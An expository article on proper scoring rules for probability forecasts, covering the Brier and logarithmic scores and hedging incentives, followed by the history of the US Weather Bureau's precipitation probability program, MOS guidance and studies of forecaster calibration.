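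The result depends on squaring the error. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, Mitchell and Ferro discuss a score based on the absolute distance between the forecast and the outcome, an example they credit to Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein. For a forecast $p$ and a belief $q$, the expected score is $p+q-2pq$, or $q+p(1-2q)$. If $q$ is below 50%, raising the forecast worsens the expected score, so the best report is 0%. If $q$ is above 50%, the best report is 100%. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% expects a score of 0.42 from reporting 30% and a better score of 0.30 from reporting 0%.

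Under the absolute-error score, forecasters therefore have a reason to turn their probabilities back into yes-or-no forecasts with a threshold of 50%. Once they do, the score is the share of forecasts that were wrong, or 100% minus Finley's percent correct. On the twenty invented April days, Cole scores 0.30 and Ames scores 0.34, so Cole wins despite giving percentages that were badly wrong.

In *Playing the score*, Jolliffe compares two statements about hedging from a 1967 note by Murphy and Epstein. One is that meteorologists should not hedge, because their probabilities should express their true beliefs. The other, originally from a panel discussion published in 1952, is that meteorologists can and should be expected to hedge if it gets them the best possible score. Both are plausible, but they conflict whenever a dishonest forecast has a better expected score than an honest one. Murphy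 and Epstein called a scoring system proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs, and strictly proper if they can get it only that way. A system that gave every forecast the same score would be proper but not strictly proper, and it would give forecasters no reason to be honest.

A good forecaster needs knowledge as well as honesty. Winkler and Murphy (1968) proposed two standards for people who assess probabilities. Broadly, the normative standard is that the numbers obey the rules of probability and express the person's beliefs, while the substantive standard concerns how much the person knows about the weather. The psychologist J. Frank Yates made a similar distinction in *External Correspondence* (1982), observing that forecasts can satisfy every axiom of probability and still be worthless for anticipating events. If Boyd sincerely believed 30% every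 day, Boyd could meet the normative standard perfectly while knowing nothing about any particular day.

Forecasters usually have to round their beliefs or choose from a set of ranges. Rounding to the nearest 10% does no harm, because the permitted number closest to the belief always has the best expected Brier score. Ranges of unequal width can give a forecaster a better expected score for choosing the wrong range. Mitchell and Ferro consider a scale that includes the ranges 12.5–25% and 25–50%, with each forecast scored at the midpoint of its range. A belief of 26% falls in the higher range, but it is closer to the midpoint of the lower range (18.75%) than to the midpoint of the higher one (37.5%), so the forecaster expects a better score from choosing the lower range. They prove that scoring at midpoints keeps the Brier score proper only when all the ranges have the same width.

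### Small misreports are cheap

A misreport of 10 percentage points worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01. A misreport of 5 points worsens it by 0.0025, and one of 40 points by 0.16. The penalty depends only on the size of the misreport, so it is the same for believing 30% and saying 40% as for believing 40% and saying 30%. The statistician L. J. Savage proved in 1971 that, for yes-or-no events, only the quadratic score has this symmetry (Bickel 2007, *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*).

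Luck can easily hide a penalty of 0.01. Suppose the chance of rain is 30% on each of 100 days, and one forecaster says 30% every day while another says 40%. The second forecaster gets the better score if it rains on more than 35 of the days, which happens about 12% of the time. On average, the honest forecaster's lead takes more than 300 such forecasts to reach twice its standard error.

The Brier score limits how far a forecaster with other motives will stray from the truth, but it only weakly discourages small distortions, so even a weak outside motive can move a forecast. A forecaster who dislikes complaints about unexpected rain might value each percentage point added to the forecast as much as a 0.001 improvement in the score. Adding 5 points is then worth 0.005 to the forecaster and worsens the expected score by 0.0025. A sixth point would worsen the score by slightly more than it is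 worth, so the forecaster stops at 5. If the motive were half as strong, the forecaster would still add 2 or 3 points. Making the score matter twice as much to the forecaster would also halve the best amount to add, but wouldn't eliminate it.

The same arithmetic determines how much a forecaster gains by studying the weather. Without the morning map, the best forecast for the April station is Boyd's 30%, which scores 0.21. Ames used the map to distinguish 10% days from 50% days and scored 0.17. Each of Ames's beliefs lies 20 points from 30%, so the map lowers the average score by 0.2², or 0.04. Liu and Saona (2026) point out in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* that a proper score may reward honesty without making it worthwhile to do the research first.

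Other proper scores reward research more strongly. According to *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020), the quadratic score can be very far from the best choice for encouraging effort. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2020) describes a forecaster who estimates the bias of a coin and pays for each practice flip. The choice of proper score affects how many flips are worth paying for, and therefore how precise the final forecast is.

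In the simplest case, where the forecaster either does the research or skips it, Liu and Saona explain that the strongest incentive comes from a score that treats all forecasts above the usual frequency alike, and all forecasts below it alike. For the April station, such a rule could give 1 point for rain after a forecast above 30%, 3/7 of a point for a dry day after a forecast below 30%, and nothing otherwise. A forecaster would average 0.30 points without the map, whichever forecast they gave, and 0.44 with it. That gain of 0.14 is more than three times the gain under the Brier score on a scale of the same length. But this rule gives the forecaster no reason to distinguish a 50% day from a 90% day. A weather service that wants exact percentages has to accept a weaker reward for effort, and rely more on professional pride and supervision to get forecasters to read the maps.

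### The logarithmic score

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. The table gives the expected scores for someone who believes the chance of rain is 30%.

| Report | Brier score | Absolute error | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
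| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 40% | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The logarithmic score also gives small penalties for small misreports, but it penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. If one forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30% and says 26%, and another believes it is 5% and says 1%, each loses 0.0016 on the Brier score. On the logarithmic score, the first loses 0.004 and the second loses 0.041, about ten times as much. A single wet day after a forecast of 0% makes the year's logarithmic average infinite, however good the other forecasts were, whereas any one forecast adds at most 1 to the Brier total.

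With three or more outcomes, the Brier score can also produce results that seem unfair. Suppose one forecaster gives rain 50%, snow 50% and dry weather 0%, and another gives rain 45% and splits the rest evenly between snow and dry weather. If it rains, the first forecaster gets the worse Brier score, 0.50 against 0.45 on Brier's original scale, despite having given rain the higher probability. The first forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, because that score depends only on the probability given to rain. Such reversals can't happen with only two outcomes, and they may matter little over a long record. Bickel rescored the exams of 1,030 Stanford students who had given a probability to each possible answer. The quadratic and logarithmic scores ranked the students almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.991.

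### Three parts of the Brier score

A poor Brier score may come from bad percentages, from an inability to tell wet days from dry ones, or from weather that is hard to forecast. The meteorologist Frederick Sanders separated some of these causes in 1963, and Murphy took the separation further in 1973. Yates sets out both versions. To use Murphy's, one first groups the forecasts by their stated probability. Suppose the forecaster gave the probability $f_k$ on $N_k$ of N occasions, that the event followed on a share $d_k$ of those occasions, and that it occurred on a share d of all occasions. Then

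$$\text{Brier score} = d(1-d) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k(f_k-d_k)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k(d_k-d)^2$$

The first term is the uncertainty, which depends on the weather and not on the forecasts. The second is the calibration error. The third is the resolution, which has a minus sign because it improves the score.

It rained on 30% of the twenty April days, so the uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for every forecaster. It rained on 10% of the days when Cole said 0%, and on 50% of the days when Cole said 100%. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The rain frequency in each group is 20 percentage points from the overall frequency, so the resolution is 0.2² = 0.04.

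| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Boyd | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Cole | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Raw Brier scores can mislead when two forecasters' cases differ in uncertainty. Yates describes two doctors who estimate the chance that their patients have a disease. The first has the better score, 0.13 against 0.23. But 10% of the first doctor's patients had the disease, compared with 45% of the second's, so the uncertainty was 0.09 for the first and about 0.25 for the second. The first doctor did worse than someone who gave every patient a 10% chance, and the second did slightly better than someone who gave every patient 45%.

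Unskilled forecasters also get different Brier scores depending on the number they choose. At the April station, forecasting 30% every day scores 0.21 and forecasting 50% every day scores 0.25. Jolliffe and Stephenson call a score equitable if all such forecasts have the same expected result. They prove that no proper score for probabilities can be equitable if it averages the results of separate forecasts. If the chance of rain is 30%, an equitable score must give every constant forecast the same expected result, but a strictly proper score must give 30% the best one. Jolliffe and Stephenson consider propriety more important. Brier had seen the difference in scores as an advantage because it encourages a forecaster with no skill to use climatology.

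According to Zhu and Ebert, statisticians can in principle always correct poor calibration afterward, but this cannot improve resolution. Two misreports that raise the Brier score by the same amount can therefore do different amounts of damage. If Ames shades forecasts of 10% and 50% to 20% and 40%, the calibration error rises to 0.01 and the resolution stays at 0.04, so a reader who kept a tally of the outcomes could undo the shading. If another forecaster correctly believes 20% on half the days and 40% on the other half, but says 30% on all of them, the score also rises by 0.01, but the loss is in resolution and a tally cannot restore it.

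### Why calibration is a bad target on its own

A weather service that graded only calibration would have no reason to prefer Ames to Boyd, and over a short record it would probably prefer Boyd. Suppose there are twenty new April days, and the real chances are again 10% on the settled days and 50% on the unsettled ones. Even if a forecaster gets every probability right, luck will push the observed frequencies away from the stated ones. The calibration error averages 0.017 for Ames, twice Boyd's 0.0085, even though Ames gives people more information. Boyd's error is smaller because Boyd puts all twenty days into one group, so more of the luck cancels out.

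The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that, over a short run, a calibration score encourages forecasters to ignore what they know about a particular case and use the more predictable frequency of a larger group.

Forecasters can also repair a poor calibration record by later giving forecasts they don't believe. Suppose a forecaster has said 30% nine times this month and it rained twice. On the tenth day a storm is approaching, and the forecaster is 90% sure of rain. If the forecaster says 30% again and it rains, the record will show rain on three days in ten, which is perfect calibration, but the public will have received a 30% forecast on a day when rain was very likely. Under the Brier score, saying 30% instead of 90% adds 0.6², or 0.36, to the expected penalty for that day. Later forecasts can't cancel this penalty because the score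 compares each forecast with its own outcome.

### What the proof assumes

The proof that honesty is best assumes that forecasters care only about their expected score. People who dislike risk may prefer a safer result to a better average, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not it rains. Liu and Saona give the example of an analyst who believes that a project has a 75% chance of success and receives up to 100 units of money under a quadratic rule. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50% pays 75 in either case, which a sufficiently cautious analyst would prefer.

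Bickel cites a 1971 calculation by Murphy and Winkler in which a risk-averse forecaster who believes 90% does best by reporting about 64%. Risk-seeking forecasters instead shift their reports toward 0% or 100%. In Bickel's own calculations, which cover many more cases, most of the distortions are small, and they are usually smallest under the logarithmic score. The problem should also be smaller for a forecaster whose employer averages several hundred forecasts a year, because no single forecast can affect the average much.

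An employer who knew exactly how much a forecaster disliked risk could adjust the score so that honesty was again the best strategy. Liu and Saona looked for rules that work without that knowledge, keeping forecasters honest at every level of risk aversion within a standard model. Apart from rules that ignore the forecast and special treatment of forecasts of 0% and 100%, they found only rules that give a fixed reward when the outcome rated more likely occurs and a smaller one when it does not. Such a rule is a form of percent correct, and it gives the forecaster no reason to report an exact percentage.

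The proof also assumes that forecasters cannot affect the outcome. Weather forecasters meet this condition better than most people who state probabilities, because their forecasts don't change whether it rains. A builder can improve the score for a 90% forecast of finishing on time by working late, or for a 10% forecast by slowing down.

Finally, the proof assumes that the employer judges forecasters by the score itself, not by their rank. A bold forecast may improve a forecaster's chance of finishing first even though it makes the expected score worse. Some skill scores are also improper, although Murphy calculated that for one common type the incentive to hedge nearly vanishes when the score covers 100 or more forecasts.

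## How weather services made probability scoring part of daily work

A nationwide American program of rain probabilities began fifteen years after Brier's paper. In the meantime, a few Weather Bureau offices and one private firm tried probabilities on their own. The Short Range Forecast Development Section, a research group in Washington under Roger Allen, tried Brier's score early on. According to Glahn (2022), in *50 Years of Model Interpretation at the Meteorological Development Laboratory*, Allen also coordinated research forecasters at about a dozen local offices, who did statistical studies of their districts' weather.

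In the winter of 1949–50, forecasters in Salt Lake City attached confidence factors to their rain and temperature forecasts. The Travelers Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1955. The Weather Bureau did the same in Los Angeles in 1956 and San Francisco in 1957, according to *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975). Halbert Root analyzed four winters of the San Francisco forecasts and concluded that experienced forecasters could give economically useful probabilities up to two days ahead.

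The Philadelphia office ran a two-year trial of probability forecasts from February 1963. Stallard, in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, complained that forecasters too often said "rain" or "no rain" to avoid criticism, though they lacked the skill to be so definite. Vaguer words were little better, since "chance" meant 50% to some forecasters and less than 20% to others. The percentages worked well for the next day. For the period 12 to 24 hours after the weather map, it rained on 37 of the 61 occasions when Philadelphia's forecasters said 60%, and on 28 of the 35 when they said 80%. Their forecasts improved on climatology by 41% for this period, but by only 5% for 36 to 48 hours ahead.

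Stallard therefore suggested coarser steps, mostly of 20 percentage points, for forecasts more than 36 hours ahead. He also wanted to check forecasts against five or ten rain gauges instead of one. In a five-month test with ten stations, the improvement over climatology rose from 40% to 55%, though the test also changed the definition of rain to include a trace that lasted more than an hour. The national program adopted neither idea.

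### The 1965 program

In June 1965 George Cressman, the Weather Bureau's director of National Meteorological Services, told the regional directors in a memo that he wanted probabilities in forecasts wherever they were appropriate. *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs* (Diemer, 1966) reprints the memo. Cressman wanted to tell the public how uncertain the forecasts were, and he thought most people would find verification statistics hard to use. He did not mention Brier's argument for a score that would not distort forecasts. He expected the Bureau would have to educate the public first and give some forecasters brief training.

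The nationwide program began in 1965 with practice forecasts. From October 1965 to March 1966, forecasters in the Western Region made probability forecasts that they did not release to the public. Six forecast centers sent out guidance, and 26 local stations then made their own forecasts, usually four times a day, for five periods reaching up to 72 hours ahead. Dickey (1966) compiled the Southern Region's results for January to March 1966 in *Summary of probability of precipitation forecasts in the southern region*.

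The western stations worked out the Brier penalty for each forecast themselves. Regional headquarters converted these penalties into a percentage improvement over climatology and returned the results every month. Over the first 36 hours, the centers' guidance improved on climatology by an average of 14%, and the local stations' forecasts by 21%. Beyond 36 hours, the improvements were only 3% and 6%. Diemer judged that nearly all the stations had become proficient. He advised against setting one cutoff beyond which every station would copy the guidance, because some could improve on it at longer forecast ranges than others.

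In January 1966 the region extended the practice to 16 more stations, which plotted their own calibration curves. By then the first results had shown that forecasters were giving too many high probabilities, such as 60%, 70% and 80%. In its new instructions, the region told stations in dry places to use high probabilities with caution and to make considerable use of 2% and 5%. It compared a 20% forecast where it rains 4% of the time to a 100% forecast where it rains 20% of the time, since both are five times the local frequency of rain. Although the warning was reasonable, the comparison was misleading because a 20% forecast still leaves an 80% chance of dry weather.

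### One forecast through the system

The Western Region began releasing its probabilities to the public in April 1966. National verification started the same month, and a 20-year summary by the National Weather Service (1986) describes how it worked.

Early one winter morning in 1967, a hypothetical forecaster on the East Coast is preparing the forecast for that night. Between 3:30 and 4 a.m., a chart of rain probabilities drawn by another forecaster at the National Meteorological Center arrives by facsimile. The local forecaster finds the verification station on the chart and reads off a probability of 30%. After studying the local weather, the forecaster settles on 50%, and the public forecast goes out at about 5 a.m.

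The forecaster enters both numbers on a daily form, which allows 13 values: 0, 2, 5, 10, 20 and so on in tens up to 100%. The forecast covers the 12 hours from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. Only the station's official rain gauge counts, and it usually stands at an airport outside the city, so the night can go down as dry even if it has poured downtown. Suppose that climatology for the station and month is 20%:

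| | Probability | Score if wet | Score if dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local forecast | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Guidance | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Climatology | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

A single night's score is a poor measure of a forecaster's skill, so the agency averaged the scores over half-year seasons. It then calculated the percentage improvement over climatology, the same skill score that was 19% for Ames. For climatology, it used each station's rain frequency in each month, from 15 years of records. The first warm season, April to September 1966, produced nearly 89,000 local forecasts with matching observations. They improved on climatology by about 22% for the first 12-hour period and by 6% for the third.

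The number a forecaster entered for each station was supposed to reflect the forecast released to the public. Because that forecast could cover a whole state, forecasters had some latitude in choosing the number for a single gauge, and the graded number could differ from the one the public received. A forecaster could have exaggerated the chance of rain in public and entered a more honest number on the form. The National Weather Service does not report that anyone did this, but the early record shows what forecasters submitted for grading, which may not always match what they told the public.

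### What forecasters learned from their scores

Stations in the Western Region received their results as monthly computer printouts. Tables showed how often it had rained after each stated percentage, so a station could see whether its 70% forecasts were too high. Dickey (1967), in *Verification of Operational Probability of Precipitation Forecasts, April 1966-March 1967*, compared 43 stations over the first year of public forecasts. Two stations might both average 0.11 on the Brier score, yet one could perform well below the regional standard and the other above it, because rain was more frequent at the second. Dickey therefore preferred to compare stations by their improvement over climatology. San Francisco, for example, was average for "today", but only three stations did better for "tonight" or "tomorrow".

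*Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) cites two notes that Lawrence Hughes of the Central Region wrote for forecasters. The first, from 1965, covered forecasting the probability of precipitation in 36 pages. The second, from 1967, covered using the region's verification printout to improve the forecasts. Dickey refers readers to the first for the drawbacks of measuring improvement over climatology. One drawback is that the same reduction in Brier score is a larger percentage improvement at a station where rain is rarer. Lowering the score by 0.01 is a 26% improvement where it rains 4% of the time, but only a 5% improvement where it rains 30% of the time. In practice, though, Dickey found no significant relation between the western stations' improvement scores and how often it rained.

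Dickey's results covered whole stations, not individual forecasters. This weakened the incentive that Brier had described. If five forecasters share a station's work equally and one of them always misreports by 10 percentage points, the station's expected score worsens by only 0.002. Ranking stations also departed from the conditions of Brier's proof. Dickey urged forecasters to keep their own records, calculate their own Brier scores and draw calibration graphs. Anyone who did so would have had much better feedback than the official system gave.

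Such records could reveal a bias, like saying 70% when 50% would be right, but they could not fix poor resolution, which accounted for most of the Brier score. Dickey wrote that forecasters needed closer study of each day's weather, better forecasts of large-scale winds and pressure patterns, and more local knowledge to improve resolution.

The usual tables also didn't show how often it rained when a local forecast of, say, 50% coincided with guidance of 30%. They showed only how often it rained after each forecast separately. The combined figure would have been useful to a forecaster deciding whether to overrule the guidance. Sangster and Manker (1986), in *Some Proposals for Modifying the Probability of Precipitation Program*, proposed a table of every combination of local and guidance percentages. With the usual 12 percentages it would have had 144 cells, so they cut the number of percentages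 to six.

They tested the idea on 62 days of forecasts for 30 stations in the Central Region. Sangster made forecasts from a new weather model and compared them with the computer guidance, which used an older one. When the guidance was 30% and Sangster said 50%, it rained 20 of 38 times, so raising the probability was justified. When the guidance was 10% and Sangster said 0%, it rained 6 of 29 times, so lowering it was a mistake. Separate scores for the forecaster and the guidance could show which did better overall, but not which changes had helped.

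### Resistance and training

Murphy and Winkler (1973) reported in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* that rain probabilities at first met some resistance from both forecasters and the public. By the early 1970s, both groups seemed to regard them as an important part of the forecast. Even so, many forecasters disagreed with the official definition of these probabilities. Murphy and Winkler surveyed forecasters across the country by mail in 1972 and received 689 replies to 1,015 questionnaires. Only 40% of respondents preferred to define the probability of precipitation as the chance of rain at a point, while 36% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area. Some said they used other definitions when preparing forecasts.

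An experiment in St. Louis the following winter showed that the confusion went beyond wording. Fourteen forecasters gave the chance of rain at each of five gauges and the chance of rain at one or more of 20 gauges across the area. In 685 of 771 cases, the probability they gave for the whole area equaled the highest they gave for any of the five gauges. This is sometimes right, for instance when all the probabilities are zero, but Winkler and Murphy found that it rained somewhere in the area considerably more often than the forecasters had predicted. Their point forecasts were quite well calibrated, so their experience with point probabilities had not taught them to estimate area probabilities.

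Murphy and Winkler recommended training in probability and statistics. They considered short courses at regional headquarters and lectures in the service's existing training course, but favored a self-study manual because it could reach every forecaster quickly and cheaply. They also wanted forecasters to think in probabilities about other kinds of weather, even when the public forecast gave a single answer. They suggested a free brochure and a continuing education program for the public.

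### From punched cards to a national archive

National verification took a lot of clerical work. At first, staff copied the daily forms onto punched cards and sent them to headquarters, which took over the punching in May 1971. In March 1974, offices switched to cards with pencil marks that a computer could read directly. From July 1975, central computers collected the local forecasts from coded bulletins, so forecasters no longer had to make a separate entry for verification.

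From October 1983, a program at each local office matched the forecast, the guidance and the observed weather twice a day. Forecasters could correct entries the program had stored wrongly. Dallavalle and Dagostaro, in *Objective Interpretation of Numerical Weather Prediction Model Output*, describe how the system moved to new office computers in January 2000 and was nearing its end by 2004, as forecasters began to prepare forecasts on maps divided into grids. A later National Weather Service directive confirms that the old program for verifying public forecasts no longer operates.

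Errors rose temporarily with each new system. The archive has no data for April 1970 because the agency changed how it compiled its seasons. After a computer change in January 1982, many local forecasts, mostly in the Eastern Region, were lost until the new program started in late 1983.

In 1986 the National Weather Service announced a single archive of local forecasts, guidance and observations from April 1966 to March 1986. Earlier studies of whether forecasts had improved had used less uniform records, and their results varied. The new archive covered 100 stations in the contiguous United States, about 80 of them in any one year, and gave preference to stations with long records. It took up about six magnetic tapes, which researchers could buy for $160 each.

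### A machine rival

Meteorologists tested forecasting rules against human judgment before they had computers. Around 1950, Jack Thompson tested a set of charts for forecasting rain in Los Angeles. The official forecasters knew about the test, could see what the charts predicted and sometimes had more recent data. Glahn recounts that the charts still gave slightly better forecasts, although the difference was not statistically significant.

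Numerical weather models later made such methods much more powerful. A numerical model uses physical equations to calculate how the atmosphere will change. The early models could predict winds and pressure patterns high above the ground, but not the chance of rain at a particular airport, so meteorologists used statistics to estimate local weather from the models' predictions. Glahn describes two ways to do this in *Statistics in Hydrometeorological Forecasting*. The "perfect prog" method finds how local weather has depended on the observed state of the upper air, then applies that relationship to the model's prediction as if the prediction were perfect. Model output statistics (MOS) instead relates local weather to the model's past predictions, which lets it account for the model's errors.

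At the April station, it rains on 10% of settled days and 50% of unsettled days. Suppose a model predicts the type of day three days ahead and gets 30% of each type wrong. The perfect prog method would still forecast 10% and 50%. But only 70% of the days the model predicts to be unsettled are unsettled, so it rains on 38% of them (0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%). It rains on 22% of the days the model predicts to be settled. MOS would therefore forecast 22% and 38%, for a Brier score of 0.204. The perfect prog method would score 0.218, worse than the 0.21 for climatology.

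MOS gets its percentages by regression. Let $y_i$ be 1 if it rained on past occasion i and 0 if it did not, and let $x_{i1}, \ldots, x_{ik}$ be k quantities that the model predicted for that occasion, such as humidity and wind. The forecast probability is

$$\hat p_i = a + b_1x_{i1} + \cdots + b_kx_{ik}$$

and the regression chooses a and the b's to make

$$\sum_i (y_i-\hat p_i)^2$$

as small as possible. Divided by the number of occasions, this sum is the Brier score. The regression therefore finds whichever equation of this form would have had the best Brier score on the past data. For the original twenty April days, let x be 1 on unsettled days and 0 on settled ones. The best equation is $\hat p = 0.1 + 0.4x$, which gives exactly Ames's forecasts of 10% and 50%. An equation with more predictors can produce values below 0 or above 1, and meteorologists simply changed those to 0% or 100%.

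The Weather Bureau issued its first MOS forecasts in June 1968, for the eastern United States. In January 1972 the agency, by then renamed the National Weather Service, began using MOS rain probabilities in place of those prepared by forecasters at the National Meteorological Center. From then on, local forecasters' probabilities were recorded alongside computer-generated ones.

The earlier human guidance was sometimes easy to beat. Until April 1969 it gave only 0% or 100% for the first forecast period, as Cole did, so it could not get a good Brier score on uncertain days. MOS was harder to beat, but local forecasters still did better in its first warm season. Their early-morning forecasts for "today" improved on climatology by 26.9%, compared with 19.8% for MOS.

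Local forecasters usually saw the guidance before they made their own forecasts, so the two were not independent. The recorded scores for MOS also understate what it could do at times. Dallavalle and Dagostaro explain that forecasters often had two or more versions of MOS, and that the "official" version used for verification was the one the collection software could handle, not necessarily the newest or most accurate.

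### Adoption in other countries

Rain probabilities reached the Dutch public in 1975, ten years after the American program began, and they reached the German media in the late 1980s. Neither Cooke's scale in Australia nor the Met Office's monthly ensemble trials in Britain gave the public a daily percentage chance of rain.

Many countries also developed MOS systems, some to replace perfect prog. Canadian researchers were studying perfect prog by 1968, and Canada had a MOS system by 2003. MOS needs a long run of past predictions from the same model, and Glahn notes that perfect prog and methods based only on observations remain in use where those predictions are lacking.

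## How well calibrated forecasters became, and why

The first forecasters to work under the Brier score were not well calibrated. Besides the ten forecasts in his worked example, Brier published results for a longer series of 85 rain forecasts, grouped by the stated probability:

| Stated chance of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
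| 80–100% | 50% |

It rained more often when the stated chance was higher, so the forecasts did separate wetter occasions from drier ones. But the percentages were too high in every group except perhaps the lowest. When the forecast was at least 80%, it rained only half the time. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale. The potential improvement was large, because saying 90% when the real chance is 50% worsens the expected score (in its halved form) from 0.25 to 0.41.

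Brier did not give the number of forecasts in each group. If the top group held only two, a single dry occasion would produce the 50%. If it held ten, a forecaster whose 90% forecasts were well calibrated would see five or more dry occasions in only about one in 600 such groups. Bad luck is a less likely explanation for the whole table, because the errors in the four upper groups are all in the same direction.

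Other forecasters were well calibrated before anyone graded them this way. Hallenbeck's 1920 forecasts for the Pecos Valley in New Mexico were reportedly well calibrated, 30 years before Brier published his score. The Philadelphia office's next-day percentages also closely matched how often the forecast weather occurred in 1963–65, before the national program began. When Frederick Sanders used the Brier score to grade probability forecasts by instructors and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, their percentages were only slightly too high.

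These early cases make it hard to credit good calibration to the score alone. Brier's colleagues were scored with it and were overconfident, while Hallenbeck had no such score. The cases also differ in place, season and length of forecast, and the Philadelphia forecasters knew someone would check their numbers.

### Rain percentages and temperature ranges

By the 1970s, American forecasters had several years of practice with rain probabilities. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from daily forecasting and experiments that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for high and low temperatures.

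Forecasters did not normally attach probabilities to temperatures, so the temperature experiments could show whether practice with rain carried over to a new task. In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (1974), Murphy and Winkler worked with four forecasters at the Denver office from August 1972 to March 1973. The four had been forecasting for 26 years on average and had used probabilities for four to eight years.

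Each forecaster first named a middle temperature that the actual high or low was equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Two of the forecasters then chose ranges that they believed had a 50% and a 75% chance of containing the actual temperature. If the middle temperature for tomorrow's high was 70°F, a forecaster might divide the temperatures below 70°F into two equally likely parts at 67°F, then divide the part below 67°F the same way at 64°F. Doing the same above 70°F might give 73°F and 77°F. The 50% range would then be 67°F to 73°F, and the 75% range would be 64°F to 77°F.

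The other two forecasters did the reverse. They took ranges 5°F and 9°F wide, centered on the middle temperature, and stated the probability that the actual temperature would fall inside each. Murphy and Winkler compared the stated probabilities with the results:

| Task | Average stated probability | Share of temperatures inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a 50% range | 50% | 45% |
| Choose a 75% range | 75% | 73% |
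| Judge a 5°F range | 60% | 46% |
| Judge a 9°F range | 80% | 66% |

The forecasters who chose their own ranges were close to calibrated over 132 forecasts, and their forecasts were also precise. Their ranges averaged 6.2°F and 11.7°F wide, much narrower than ranges based on climatology. The forecasters who judged fixed ranges were overconfident over 122 forecasts. When they gave a 9°F range a 90% chance, the temperature fell inside it 15 times in 20. Even when they were certain, they were wrong once in 13 forecasts.

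Only two forecasters used each method, so the form of the question may not explain the difference. One of the two who judged fixed ranges chose middle temperatures that averaged 1.5°F too low, while the other three forecasters had almost no such bias. A range centered on the wrong temperature misses more often, so some of the overconfidence may have come from that person's temperature forecasts.

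Even so, experience with rain probabilities did not make forecasters calibrated at everything. The St. Louis forecasters gave good probabilities for single gauges but poor ones for the surrounding area. The Denver forecasters also had help that forecasters on ordinary shifts lacked. Before the experiment, they met with the researchers, read long instructions with sample dialogues and made practice forecasts. Those who chose ranges also finished by checking whether the temperature was as likely to fall inside the 50% range as outside it.

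### Twenty years of rising skill

The longest American record measures skill rather than calibration. For every season from 1966 to 1986, the National Weather Service calculated how much local forecasts and guidance improved on climatology. The table gives the percentage improvement for the first 12-hour period in selected warm seasons, when showers make rain harder to forecast than in winter.

| Warm season | Local, morning | Guidance, morning | Local, afternoon | Guidance, afternoon |
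|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 23.4 | – | 21.0 | – |
| 1969 | 25.3 | 14.6 | 24.4 | 15.3 |
| 1972 | 26.9 | 19.8 | 25.5 | 17.9 |
| 1975 | 24.0 | 18.0 | 21.6 | 14.3 |
| 1978 | 30.6 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 27.6 |
| 1981 | 29.1 | 26.9 | 28.4 | 26.3 |
| 1985 | 31.7 | 29.3 | 29.7 | 27.0 |

The table omits guidance for 1966 because it gave only 0% or 100% for this period. From 1969 to 1985 the guidance gained 14.7 points in the morning and 11.7 in the afternoon, while local forecasters gained 6.4 and 5.3. The forecasters' lead over the guidance shrank from about 10 points to about 2.5.

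Longer-range forecasts improved even more. For the period 36 to 48 hours ahead, the skill of local forecasts rose from about 6% in the first warm season to about 18% in 1985. By then the guidance was practically as good, only 0.4 and 0.1 points behind.

Scores varied from year to year, so the National Weather Service fitted a straight line to each series. Local morning forecasts for the first period improved by 0.48 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.67. The guidance improved by 0.92 points a year, with an interval of 0.66 to 1.19. Every rain series had a statistically significant upward trend, in both seasons and at all three forecast ranges. These are national averages, though, and some stations may have had very different trends.

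### Had rain forecasts improved at all?

Dallavalle and Dagostaro describe how meteorologists disagreed, before this archive existed, about whether forecasts had improved. In 1980 Jerome Charba and William Klein reported that local forecasts for 24 to 48 hours ahead had improved substantially over ten years. C. S. Ramage disagreed in 1982, claiming that any gain in accuracy from 1966 to 1978 was negligible except in certain regions in winter. Harry Glahn replied in 1985, in "Yes, precipitation forecasts have improved", that forecasts had become significantly better between 1967 and 1982.

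The series is so noisy that the measured gain depends heavily on which years are compared. Between the first warm season and the tenth, 1975, first-period local skill rose by only 0.6 points in both the morning and the afternoon. Using 1973 or 1978 instead of 1975 gives a gain of between 5 and 9 points.

How good the forecasts appear also depends on the measure. The National Weather Service (1983) calculated percent correct as well, counting a probability of 50% or more as a forecast of rain. By that measure, 1972 was the worst year for local forecasts between 1966 and 1981, at 82.9%. Yet the forecasts' improvement over climatology was unusually high that year. The two measures can disagree because improvement over climatology also depends on climatology's own Brier score, which was unusual in 1972.

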